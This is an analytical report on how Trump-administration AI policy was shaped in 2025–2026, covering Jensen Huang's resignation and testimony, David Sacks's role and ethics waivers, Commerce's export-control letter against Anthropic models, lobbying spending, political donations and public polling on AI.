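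### Huang's resignation and testimony

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, but he had been under pressure over reports of his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has publicly established that she was a spy, and he says he did not believe she was. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

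*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (Soni and Rooprai, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Trump urged Huang to fight for his job two days before Huang resigned. Nvidia's board at first declined to take him back, then reinstated him on 23 November. "I believe my intervention was very important," Trump told CNBC, adding that the board had done "what we wanted them to do". WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Vance had made Trump's case to the directors. Huang denies that the president pressured them.

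Here the president was influencing the company, but his reasons are relevant to the chip decisions. Trump conceded that the falling stock market had "probably" affected his thinking, and wrote that the American economy needed Huang at Nvidia. A president who believes this will give weight to Nvidia's interests even when nobody from Nvidia has contacted him. Dür counts this as a form of influence too.

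Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December and published the transcript three days later. He named Trump and Lutnick as his two primary contacts in the administration. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said of Trump (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He said he spoke with Trump and Lutnick only "a handful of times" a year each, occasionally exchanged texts with Lutnick and had been in contact with Sacks (Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang's legal team received White House 'guidance' before Congressional testimony*).

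Huang's account of a handful of conversations a year is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that Trump and Huang had discussed a single chip more than a dozen times by December 2025. Lutnick had reason to exaggerate, since he was defending a controversial decision and wanted it to look well considered. Huang was under investigation and had an interest in making his access look ordinary.

Written messages might settle the point, but Huang testified that he does not routinely keep them. He could not remember whether he had deleted any messages with Trump or Lutnick. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he also said "I don't know" 122 times.

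Before Huang testified, Sean Hayes, a deputy White House counsel, told Huang's lawyers that Trump would not use executive privilege (a president's right to keep some communications secret) to stop Huang from describing their conversations. Hayes added that the White House was relying on Huang to give "thoughtful consideration" to the effects of disclosure on foreign policy and national security. An official called such advice routine, and it may be. Huang testified under oath, but he was not an independent witness, because he owed his job partly to the president he was testifying about.

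Two days later Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In her opening statement, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of lying about chip smuggling and of lobbying successfully against export limits in the 2025 defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted chips. In the House interview he had also testified that Alice Huang never asked him to oppose export controls or to press Trump about the H200, but his testimony is the only evidence for this.

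Lutnick should be able to add to this account. He has agreed to testify publicly on 17 December, and the committee voted to subpoena him if he does not appear, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. But a senior official has suggested the White House may claim executive privilege over more of what he knows.

### The call from Sacks

In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order on reviewing new models, then cancelled. Both September accounts attribute the cancellation to Sacks. According to people who spoke to the Journal, Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Bloomberg's sources said Sacks called because he found the draft too restrictive, and that senior officials disagreed sharply about it before it reached Trump.

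Trump didn't mention Sacks in his public explanation. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he wanted to make sure it wasn't. The remark fits Sacks's arguments, but also what Trump had said about AI since returning to office. Trump's earlier views alone don't explain the timing, because he had let his staff negotiate the order for months and had invited technology leaders to the signing. Something changed his mind at the end, and the call is the only specific possible cause in either account. In a June blog post, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thezvi relays a belief at the time that Elon Musk had also lobbied against the draft.

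The cancellation surprised and annoyed Wiles and Bessent, who urged Trump to go ahead, and on 2 June he signed a revised order with a shorter review and few other changes. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the 2025 action plan, called this a "fairly major win" for the administration's safety contingent and a significant loss for Sacks's side. The lobbyist Sean Cooksey thought it a minor win for Sacks. They were using different baselines. Sacks got a shorter review than the May draft proposed, but he still did worse than if there had been no order at all, which had seemed likely for several days.

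A larger concession to the industry came before the call. The Straits Times reported that early versions of the order would have compelled companies to share their models, and Vance had suggested using the Defense Production Act to make them disclose information. The draft that Trump dropped was already voluntary. Whoever argued successfully for that change had more effect on the final order than Sacks did with his call, but neither newspaper identifies them.

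The dates are also uncertain. The Straits Times puts Trump's remark in mid-May, while thezvi puts the cancelled signing in the week before the actual signing. The government's index of withheld records includes a draft from 24 May. If The Straits Times is right, officials were working on the text again within about ten days of the remark.

### Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic's models with the government, and Axios reports that its contact was Bessent. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models, which makes its warning more credible than a competitor's would be. Amazon's warning may have concerned the jailbreak that Anthropic later described.

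Bessent first pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, an administration official told Bloomberg. Lutnick then imposed export controls in a letter. He had played a smaller part in the June order, and Bloomberg's reporters interpret the letter as an attempt to assert a role in AI policy by using a power his department already had. After the letter, a senior official said of him, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." According to Axios, he had previously been out of favour for going off message in television interviews.

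Rivalry between departments explains the choice of an export-control letter fairly well, but not why anyone wanted the models offline. Bessent's request suggests that the concern extended beyond Lutnick. It also counts against the theory that the government was simply punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, because one source called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" towards the company. Wiles had also helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. The main weakness of this account is that only one unnamed official reported the request, and that official may have wanted to show that the government tried a gentler approach first.

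A security warning is therefore the best remaining explanation for the decision to act, and Lutnick's ambitions may explain how he acted. There is little evidence about Trump's role. Axios does not quote him on the letter or report that he ordered it. Lutnick and Bessent both appeared with Trump at a G7 news conference days later, so he evidently didn't disown the letter.

Sacks does not appear in either outlet's account of this episode. The government took its strictest action yet against a frontier model soon after he had supposedly shown how much power he held. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the letter also led Anthropic and OpenAI to treat the voluntary order as mandatory, which is roughly the outcome he had tried to prevent.

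### The regulator that Hassabis proposed

In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was pitching White House officials a company-funded body that would set safety standards for AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under government supervision. The Straits Times reports that Bessent helped to develop the plan, and the Journal reports that many executives supported it.

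In separate conversations with Trump, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk questioned who would choose the proposed body's members and warned that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told him they preferred the existing approach. Trump did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

The Journal's sources say that the three executives "successfully stalled" the plan. Bloomberg's sources say only that it had not advanced beyond drafting, which ordinary delay could also explain. Trump may also have needed little persuading. In September he said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Asked whether he had concerns that AI could cause human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes him blaming safety warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things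 that won't happen".

Prior agreement is the strongest explanation here, more so than in the other three episodes, but it does not make the executives irrelevant. Trump had signed the June order despite similar instincts, after Bessent and Wiles pressed him. This time they faced three well-known executives who gave him a business reason to refuse and made it hard to claim that the industry wanted the plan. The executives' objection was similar to the one Sacks had been making about consolidation. Vance also made it when he told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

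The three also had commercial interests. Meta and Musk's xAI compete with the companies they expected to dominate the new body, and Nvidia sells more chips when development is fast. Musk's position is less clear than Zuckerberg's, because Basu lists xAI's leaders among those calling for a slower pace. He may have objected to this particular regulator without opposing all restraint.

### Calls, dinners and a stage in September

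Many people check the policy drafts that Trump's staff prepare, but an executive with his phone number can object after the work is finished. Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily over the summer to discuss AI's risks. They had regular calls with Sam Altman and with executives at Anthropic, and asked people in the industry to explain technical points. Some of their assessments drew on the NSA and the CIA, and senior health officials attended meetings about biological weapons.

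Officials have complained to AI companies that it was difficult to build a consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives contacted Trump directly. Companies, meanwhile, complain that the policy keeps changing. Each side has partly caused the problem the other complains about.

Some contacts take place in front of an audience. In September Trump phoned while Sacks and Huang were on stage at an event held by *All-In*, the technology podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Huang took the call and put the president on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. He had dismissed the need for AI regulation a few hours earlier, and Huang praised him for it. The call is good evidence of a friendly relationship, but it came too late to have influenced his statement on regulation.

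Other contacts combine policy with socialising. Altman has repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump, and Huang has travelled with him. On the day in December 2025 when Huang discussed export controls with the president, he also met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, and Democrats were not invited. Senator Mike Rounds called the discussion "very healthy", but Senator John Kennedy remained sceptical.

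The earliest such meeting in these accounts took place in June 2024, during the election campaign. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Brad Lightcap showed Trump an early version of Sora, a tool for generating video, and he and Brockman used it to picture a golf course on the moon. Trump then asked what would happen if a foreign adversary used AI to impersonate him. He was therefore worried about at least one direct threat to himself from the technology before any of the present factions existed. Wiles and Bessent have since had little success interesting him in less personal dangers.

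### Why the sources talk

Officials who describe a private argument usually took part in it or work for someone who did. After the May cancellation, Wiles and Bessent's allies had a reason to blame Sacks, because otherwise they would have had to say that Trump himself had rejected their work. Some officials disliked Sacks enough to research his investments privately, looking for ways he might profit from blocking regulation. Sacks's allies also benefit from the story, since a reputation for changing the president's mind is valuable to anyone companies might ask for help.

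The agreement between the two September accounts is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Both appeared about four months after the call and rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to both newspapers. Wiles gave the Journal's sources her understanding of a call between two other people.

Lawmakers' accounts of Huang's testimony show how easily second-hand reports go wrong. After the House interview, lawmakers told reporters that he had acknowledged deleting messages with the president. In the transcript, he said that he routinely deleted messages but could not recall whether he had deleted those. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had not been in contact with Trump since his reinstatement, according to Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*. Huang had testified that they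 spoke in the days before the interview, which contradicts Mast unless the call came before 23 November. These lawmakers had just heard the testimony in person, so officials recalling a phone call they did not hear are unlikely to be more accurate.

Stories about one powerful adviser also appeal to journalists and readers because they turn a slow dispute among several departments into a contest between people. For example, the Journal presents Trump's September remarks against regulation as a display of Sacks's power, although Trump had been saying similar things for most of his term. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) called Huang the most influential technology executive in Washington and noted that Apple's Tim Cook and then Musk had lost standing with Trump. The supposed favourite keeps changing, which suggests that Trump listens to different people on different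 subjects.

The people credited with persuading Trump also had defeats, which help test how much influence they had. Huang got his way on the H20 and the H200, but his dinner with Trump didn't prevent the April 2025 licence requirement, and the advisers kept Blackwell out of the talks with Xi. Sacks delayed one order by weeks at most. Bessent and Wiles rescued that order but couldn't get Trump to accept an industry regulator. Where the evidence is good enough to judge, people outside the government did best when Trump already leaned their way or saw a chance for a deal, and when his own officials were divided.

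## Posts, ethics waivers, lobbying and donations on the public record

The officials who blamed David Sacks for the cancelled order of May 2026 described a phone call that left no public record. Public records do cover his job, his investments and much of the money that AI companies spent in Washington. These records can establish who had a motive and who had access. They can also rule out some claims that money bought a policy, because the payment came after the decision.

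### A part-time adviser with a venture capital firm

Sacks joined the White House in January 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he founded in 2017, and said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Unlike regular officials, special government employees may take private pay for their government work.

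In September 2025 eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They pointed out in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) that it was already the administration's 167th business day. Craft said he was dividing his weeks to stay under the limit. A year has about 250 business days, so a strict half-time schedule would use about 125 of the 130 days allowed. But under ethics guidance any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit, including one spent answering White House emails from California. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, notes that these employees count their own days and that nobody has the means to remove those who stay too long.

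Federal criminal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own investments. The White House can waive this rule if it finds an official's interest too small to affect the integrity of the work. White House counsel David Warrington signed a cryptocurrency waiver for Sacks on 5 March 2025, a month after Trump fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, according to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. A second waiver, on AI, followed in June.

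| Waiver | What Sacks and Craft sold | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency, March 2025 | More than $200 million of assets, at least $85 million of it his own | Stakes in private crypto companies, under 3.8% of his investments |
| AI, June 2025 | Holdings in large AI and cloud companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI | More than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI |

Weiss (2025) reported that the crypto assets had included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2025) website, Elizabeth Warren objected that the public could not check the waiver's figures because Sacks's full financial disclosure was not public. Without the total value of his investments, the percentage does not show how large his interest was. If they were worth $1 billion (an assumed figure), 3.8% would be $38 million, which most people would consider a substantial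 interest.

The New York Times later counted 708 technology investments in his filings, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, according to TheWrap. The filings do not give the value of his remaining holdings. The count may overstate his financial interest in AI, since many software start-ups used AI in some way by 2025.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She argued that they lacked objective analysis and amounted to a pardon in advance. Sacks said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and the job had cost him money. He also said the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. In a letter quoted in The Block's *White House AI and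 crypto czar David Sacks*, his lawyers denied that he had influenced government purchases or promoted particular companies.

Sacks gave up a lot, and nobody has shown that he broke the law. But his claim about approval goes further than the crypto waiver, in which the White House wrote that it had consulted the ethics office but made the decision itself. He also would not have needed a waiver if he had no conflicting interest.

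Sacks sold his xAI holdings, but xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and Hindustan Times reports that Craft's portfolio includes a stake in SpaceX. Craft therefore has an indirect interest in a frontier developer again.

Sacks's remaining investments give him a clearer motive for some of his positions than for others. A start-up that sells hiring software would gain directly if the federal government overrode state laws like Colorado's, but it would gain much less from a lighter review of frontier models because it doesn't build any. Apart from SpaceX, Craft's holdings do not explain very well why Sacks opposed the May 2026 draft.

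### The move to PCAST

Sacks gave up his post on 26 March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, though CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* puts his departure in May. Trump had just made him co-chair, with science adviser Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which can only make recommendations.

This was formally a demotion, because a PCAST co-chair has none of the duties that Trump's December 2025 order gave the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. But his access evidently did not depend on his title. If the March date is right, he had already left the advisor post before the call that insiders credit with stopping the May order, and CBS News still described him as a key adviser in September.

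The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 other members. Most lead or used to lead companies with a direct interest in AI policy.

| Member | Company | Main interest in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Chip exports |
| Lisa Su | AMD | Chip exports |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | State AI laws, copyright, open models |
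| Sergey Brin | Google | State AI laws, copyright, review of new models |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | State AI laws and their cost to start-ups |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz | Oracle (Catz is a former chief executive) | Data centres |
| Michael Dell | Dell | Exports of AI servers |
| Jacob DeWitte | Oklo | Nuclear power for data centres |
| Bob Mumgaard | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Fusion power |

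The others are Fred Ehrsam, co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase; David Friedberg, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks; and the physicist John Martinis. Mervis (2026) notes in *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* that Martinis is the only current academic. Two thirds of the 30 members of Biden's panel had belonged to the national academies of sciences, engineering and medicine.

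Huang owned 3.61% of Nvidia when he resigned in November 2026, according to Soni and Rooprai. At the company's peak value of nearly $6 trillion, that share was worth more than $200 billion.

A seat on the council is weak evidence of influence. According to PYMNTS's *Trump Appoints 13 Tech Leaders to Emerging Technologies Advisory Committee*, the White House said the panel would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, a topic only loosely related to chip exports. Huang had won both of his main chip decisions before he joined. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk still reached the president that summer to argue against an industry regulator.

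### What lobbying reports count

Companies that employ lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which parts of the government they contacted. They do not have to report which officials they met or what they asked for. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so Huang could call the president without being named in any of these reports.

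| Company | Earlier spending | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Higher in 2025 than in 2024 | About $19 million |
| Anthropic | About $2.3 million in the first nine months of 2025 | $5.7 million |
| Nvidia | $640,000 in 2024; $6 million in 2025 by a watchdog's count | $4.7 million from its quarterly reports; $6 million by the watchdog's count |
| OpenAI | $1.3 million in the first half of 2025, including its nonprofit arm | $3.7 million |
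| Andreessen Horowitz | $2.7 million in the first nine months of 2025 | Not compared |

The totals for 2026 combine three quarterly figures. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, and the second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the figures for the other three companies come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

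*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Nvidia's figure therefore shouldn't be compared closely with the others, but the different definitions do not explain why two counts of the same reports would produce different totals. Both counts show the same trend.

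The topics companies lobby on reveal more than the amounts they spend. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its best models and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. It needed that protection to keep its promise in the September 2026 accord to set standards with its rivals. Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers chip sales to China, among other topics. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Anthropic had lobbied a year earlier on the GAIN AI Act and the "woke AI" order.

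Most of the money spent to influence AI policy comes from companies that want light regulation, though Anthropic has spent millions while supporting stricter export controls and safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

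### Gifts to Trump's causes

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, as *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports. It is the largest personal gift on record from anyone at a frontier developer to Trump's side in this term. Sacks had personally given $400,000 to a Trump campaign committee, and in May 2025, while he was advising the president, he reportedly co-hosted a dinner for the crypto industry at $1.5 million a head. The money went to a super PAC aligned with Trump. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.)

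Companies have also funded things Trump cares about other than campaigns. Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia pledged money for the new White House ballroom, with Nvidia pledging $25 million. Critics cited in *Trump Taps Zuckerberg, Huang, and Coinbase Co-Founder for Revamped Science Council* (Oramas, 2026) say that several people who later joined PCAST had each given $1 million to his inauguration. Such gifts can't help a candidate win, so a company that makes one presumably wants goodwill or doesn't want to be the one that refused.

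### Super PACs on both sides

The main AI super PACs spend on elections to Congress, where the industry has had the most trouble. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025 with backing from Brockman and investors in OpenAI, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Public First, set up a few months later, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections, according to Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026).

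The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries and about $8.5 million before the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Arab48 (2026) reported. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. Supporters and opponents together spent $21.3 million on his race. Only about 5% of the networks' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. The rest went mostly to contests within one party or in safe seats, where outside money can still decide who wins.

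Innovation Council Action started in March 2026 with a promise to spend $100 million on the midterms in support of Trump's AI policy, but it dissolved its political action committee without the committee having raised or spent anything, according to *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). Two of the group's three directors are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, Sacks's venture capital firm. The third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President Vance's relations with donors. Craft says that it neither funds nor takes part in the group and that its employees may join boards in a personal capacity. Even so, the overlap makes the group poor evidence of independent support for Sacks's views, which it repeats in its posts.

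### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration, and $187 million of the money went to Trump family entities. This is the largest reported payment, and it does not appear in any ethics waiver, lobbying report or campaign filing.

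Tahnoon also chairs G42. The two governments announced the AI campus in Abu Dhabi four months after the agreement, and G42 got its chip licence six months later.

The White House replied that there was no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty denied that the president had taken part in the sale.

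The trust is a weak defence because Trump's children run it and he can expect his family to gain when World Liberty does. The conflict-of-interest law that required Sacks to get a waiver does not apply to presidents, so nobody had to examine the matter in advance.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the payment led to the chip approval, though. Saudi Arabia has no reported stake in World Liberty, yet Humain received permission to buy the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. This suggests a single policy for the Gulf rather than a favour to one investor. But the Trump Organization has licensed its name to property developments in Saudi Arabia, so an official who wanted to please the family might have favoured both countries. American efforts to work with G42 also began before Trump returned to office. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 with the Biden administration's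 support, after the company agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

The timing fits either a bargain or a strategic decision that would have been made anyway. Messages in which an official or an Emirati negotiator linked the two deals could settle the question, but none have become public.

### Donors who lost and critics who were heard

If money reliably bought decisions, the biggest spenders should have won most often, and the administration's critics should have been shut out. Neither happened.

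| Company | Money | What went its way | What went against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Largest lobbying budget; ballroom pledge | Trump did not create an industry regulator | Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, 99 to 1 |
| Nvidia | Rapidly growing lobbying; ballroom pledge | H20 and H200 sales to China | No Blackwell sales to China; limits on rented computing |
| OpenAI | The Brockmans' $25 million | Pentagon contract for classified work | Limited release of GPT-5.6; FTC investigation |
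| Anthropic | Larger lobbying budget than OpenAI's; gifts to the Public First network | Trump's officials accepted a request about product testing | Pentagon blacklisting; two models forced offline |

Meta's defeat on state AI laws is the clearest case of heavy lobbying spending failing to secure a policy. Meta spent more than any other large technology company in the three months before the Senate rejected a ban on those laws, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), and the ban was one of its top priorities. Axios also reported then that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than its peers. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew mostly after that and was at a record by the third quarter of 2026, but two months later the Commerce Department restricted the rented computing that Chinese companies used.

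Nvidia pledged its ballroom gift in October 2025, three months after Trump allowed H20 sales again but before the H200 decision. The pledge therefore cannot have caused the H20 decision unless someone had promised it earlier.

The Brockmans' gift invites suspicion because OpenAI won classified work just as Anthropic lost it. But OpenAI had accepted terms that Anthropic refused, which is enough to explain the contract. The gift may have made officials friendlier to OpenAI, but they still asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6 four months later.

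The administration treated Anthropic more harshly than it treated any donor, which is consistent with it punishing companies that don't support it. Yet White House officials kept holding regular calls with Anthropic's executives while fighting the company in court, and they let it comment on the draft review framework. They needed Anthropic because it built some of the most capable models. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also had access despite being a critic. He went to Mar-a-Lago in December 2025 to lobby against Sacks's policies, but Trump still signed the order on state laws.

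Musk's case is the strongest evidence that donations do not reliably predict favour. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, but the two men fell out in public within months of the inauguration. They later made up, and by summer 2026 Trump was listening to Musk about AI again.

### Why spending and success can rise together

Money could have a real effect that these few cases don't show. A donor who loses might have lost by more without the gift. A larger sample would help, but other factors would still raise both spending and success, and that is the main difficulty.

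As Nvidia grows, it can afford more lobbyists, and Trump has more reason to worry about its share price. He would probably have worried in November 2026 even if Nvidia had never hired a lobbyist. People also give to politicians whose views they already like, so donors who oppose regulation will often support a president who already opposes it. Sacks's investments are similarly ambiguous, because a man who believes that AI will make the country rich will probably both buy shares in AI companies and advise a president to leave them alone.

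Conflict with the government can also lead a company to spend more on lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, then a record for the company. The Pentagon blacklisted it that quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the next quarter, when Commerce forced two of its models offline, and export controls were among its main lobbying subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government's hostility more likely caused the increase in lobbying than the other way around, though the spending totals alone can't show this.

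## Polls, the Republican coalition and the 2026 elections

Companies that wanted light regulation supplied most of the money in AI politics, but most voters thought the government was regulating AI too little. In September 2026 Trump's pollster warned Republican candidates that unqualified support for data centres would lose them votes, but Trump continued to praise data centres.

### What Americans told pollsters

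The best evidence of how opinion changed comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of largely the same people, four months apart. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey with a larger sample. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* divides its results by party. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports another survey.

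| Survey, 2026 | Sample | Answer | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults | The federal government, not the states, should lead on regulating AI | 52% | 47% | 57% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 68% | 58% | 80% |
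| Annenberg, same dates | Same | AI will be bad for jobs over the next ten years | 58% | 50% | 66% |
| Annenberg, same dates | Same | Oppose new data centres "in your area" | 61% | 54% | 69% |
| Survey researchers, August | 1,000 adults | Oppose data centres in their community | 65% | 52% | 76% |

The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% in Annenberg's first survey to 68%, which could be chance. Opposition to data centres rose by more than chance could explain, from 49% to 61% overall and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

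Only 15% of respondents said the states should lead, which the White House could cite as support for overriding state AI laws. But a third were unsure and most wanted more regulation, so the survey is poor support for replacing state laws with a lighter national standard.

How much people say they trust the government to regulate AI partly reflects what they think of the president. In 2024, when Biden was president, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence.

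People are also more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own jobs. Only 29% told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, although 30% of the sample were not working.

An AP-NORC survey from September found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about half of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a smaller share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, including 24% of Republicans.

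The wording of a question can reverse the apparent result. Tony Fabrizio, Trump's pollster, found that 61% of registered voters would allow data centres with conditions, while 28% would prohibit them. When he asked about building more of them without conditions, 65% were opposed and 24% in favour. Annenberg asked about a data centre in the respondent's own area, without mentioning conditions, and 61% were opposed.

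### Critics on the right and beyond

Steve Bannon has called AI "radioactive" and joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in demanding a pause in its development. Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, chairs a group called Humans First and has been touring the country by bus to rally conservatives against data centres. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that Trump "has some bad people in his ear". Bannon has taken his case to Mar-a-Lago, but he and Kremer mostly pressure Trump through his supporters.

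Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objects to the effect of data centres on electricity bills, according to Fortune (2025). Basu reports that by September 2026 he was also investigating AI's "existential risk". Hawley can use hearings and votes to make himself harder to ignore.

Republican governors can act without the White House. Ron DeSantis tried to regulate AI in Florida against the White House's wishes. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had courted data-centre developers, said they deserved the backlash and imposed a moratorium on new projects, according to Shivaram (2026) in *Trump's pro-data center stance is putting pressure on Republicans ahead of midterms*. He also promised to end a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year.

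Concern for children has had more effect on White House documents than most other criticism of the industry. In a December 2025 memo, Fabrizio and his colleague Bob Ward urged Republicans to pass federal AI rules that protect children, and claimed that this could turn the midterms in their favour. The left-wing site Daily Kos fairly objected in *Trump's personal pollster may find himself on the boss' naughty list* (2025) that such poll questions test messages and do not predict votes. Child protection appeared in the White House's legislative framework three months later. But Trump had already listed it in his December order, and the conservative activist Mike Davis and Senator Marsha Blackburn had been asking for it, so the memo was at most one influence among several.

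Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical in May 2026. In a Fox News poll that month, 6 in 10 Republicans preferred that the United States act independently, while 6 in 10 Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*). The result suggests why an appeal for international rules might not persuade Trump's party. Religious organisations gained a formal way to give their views in October, when Trump told his Super Intelligence Force to consult them.

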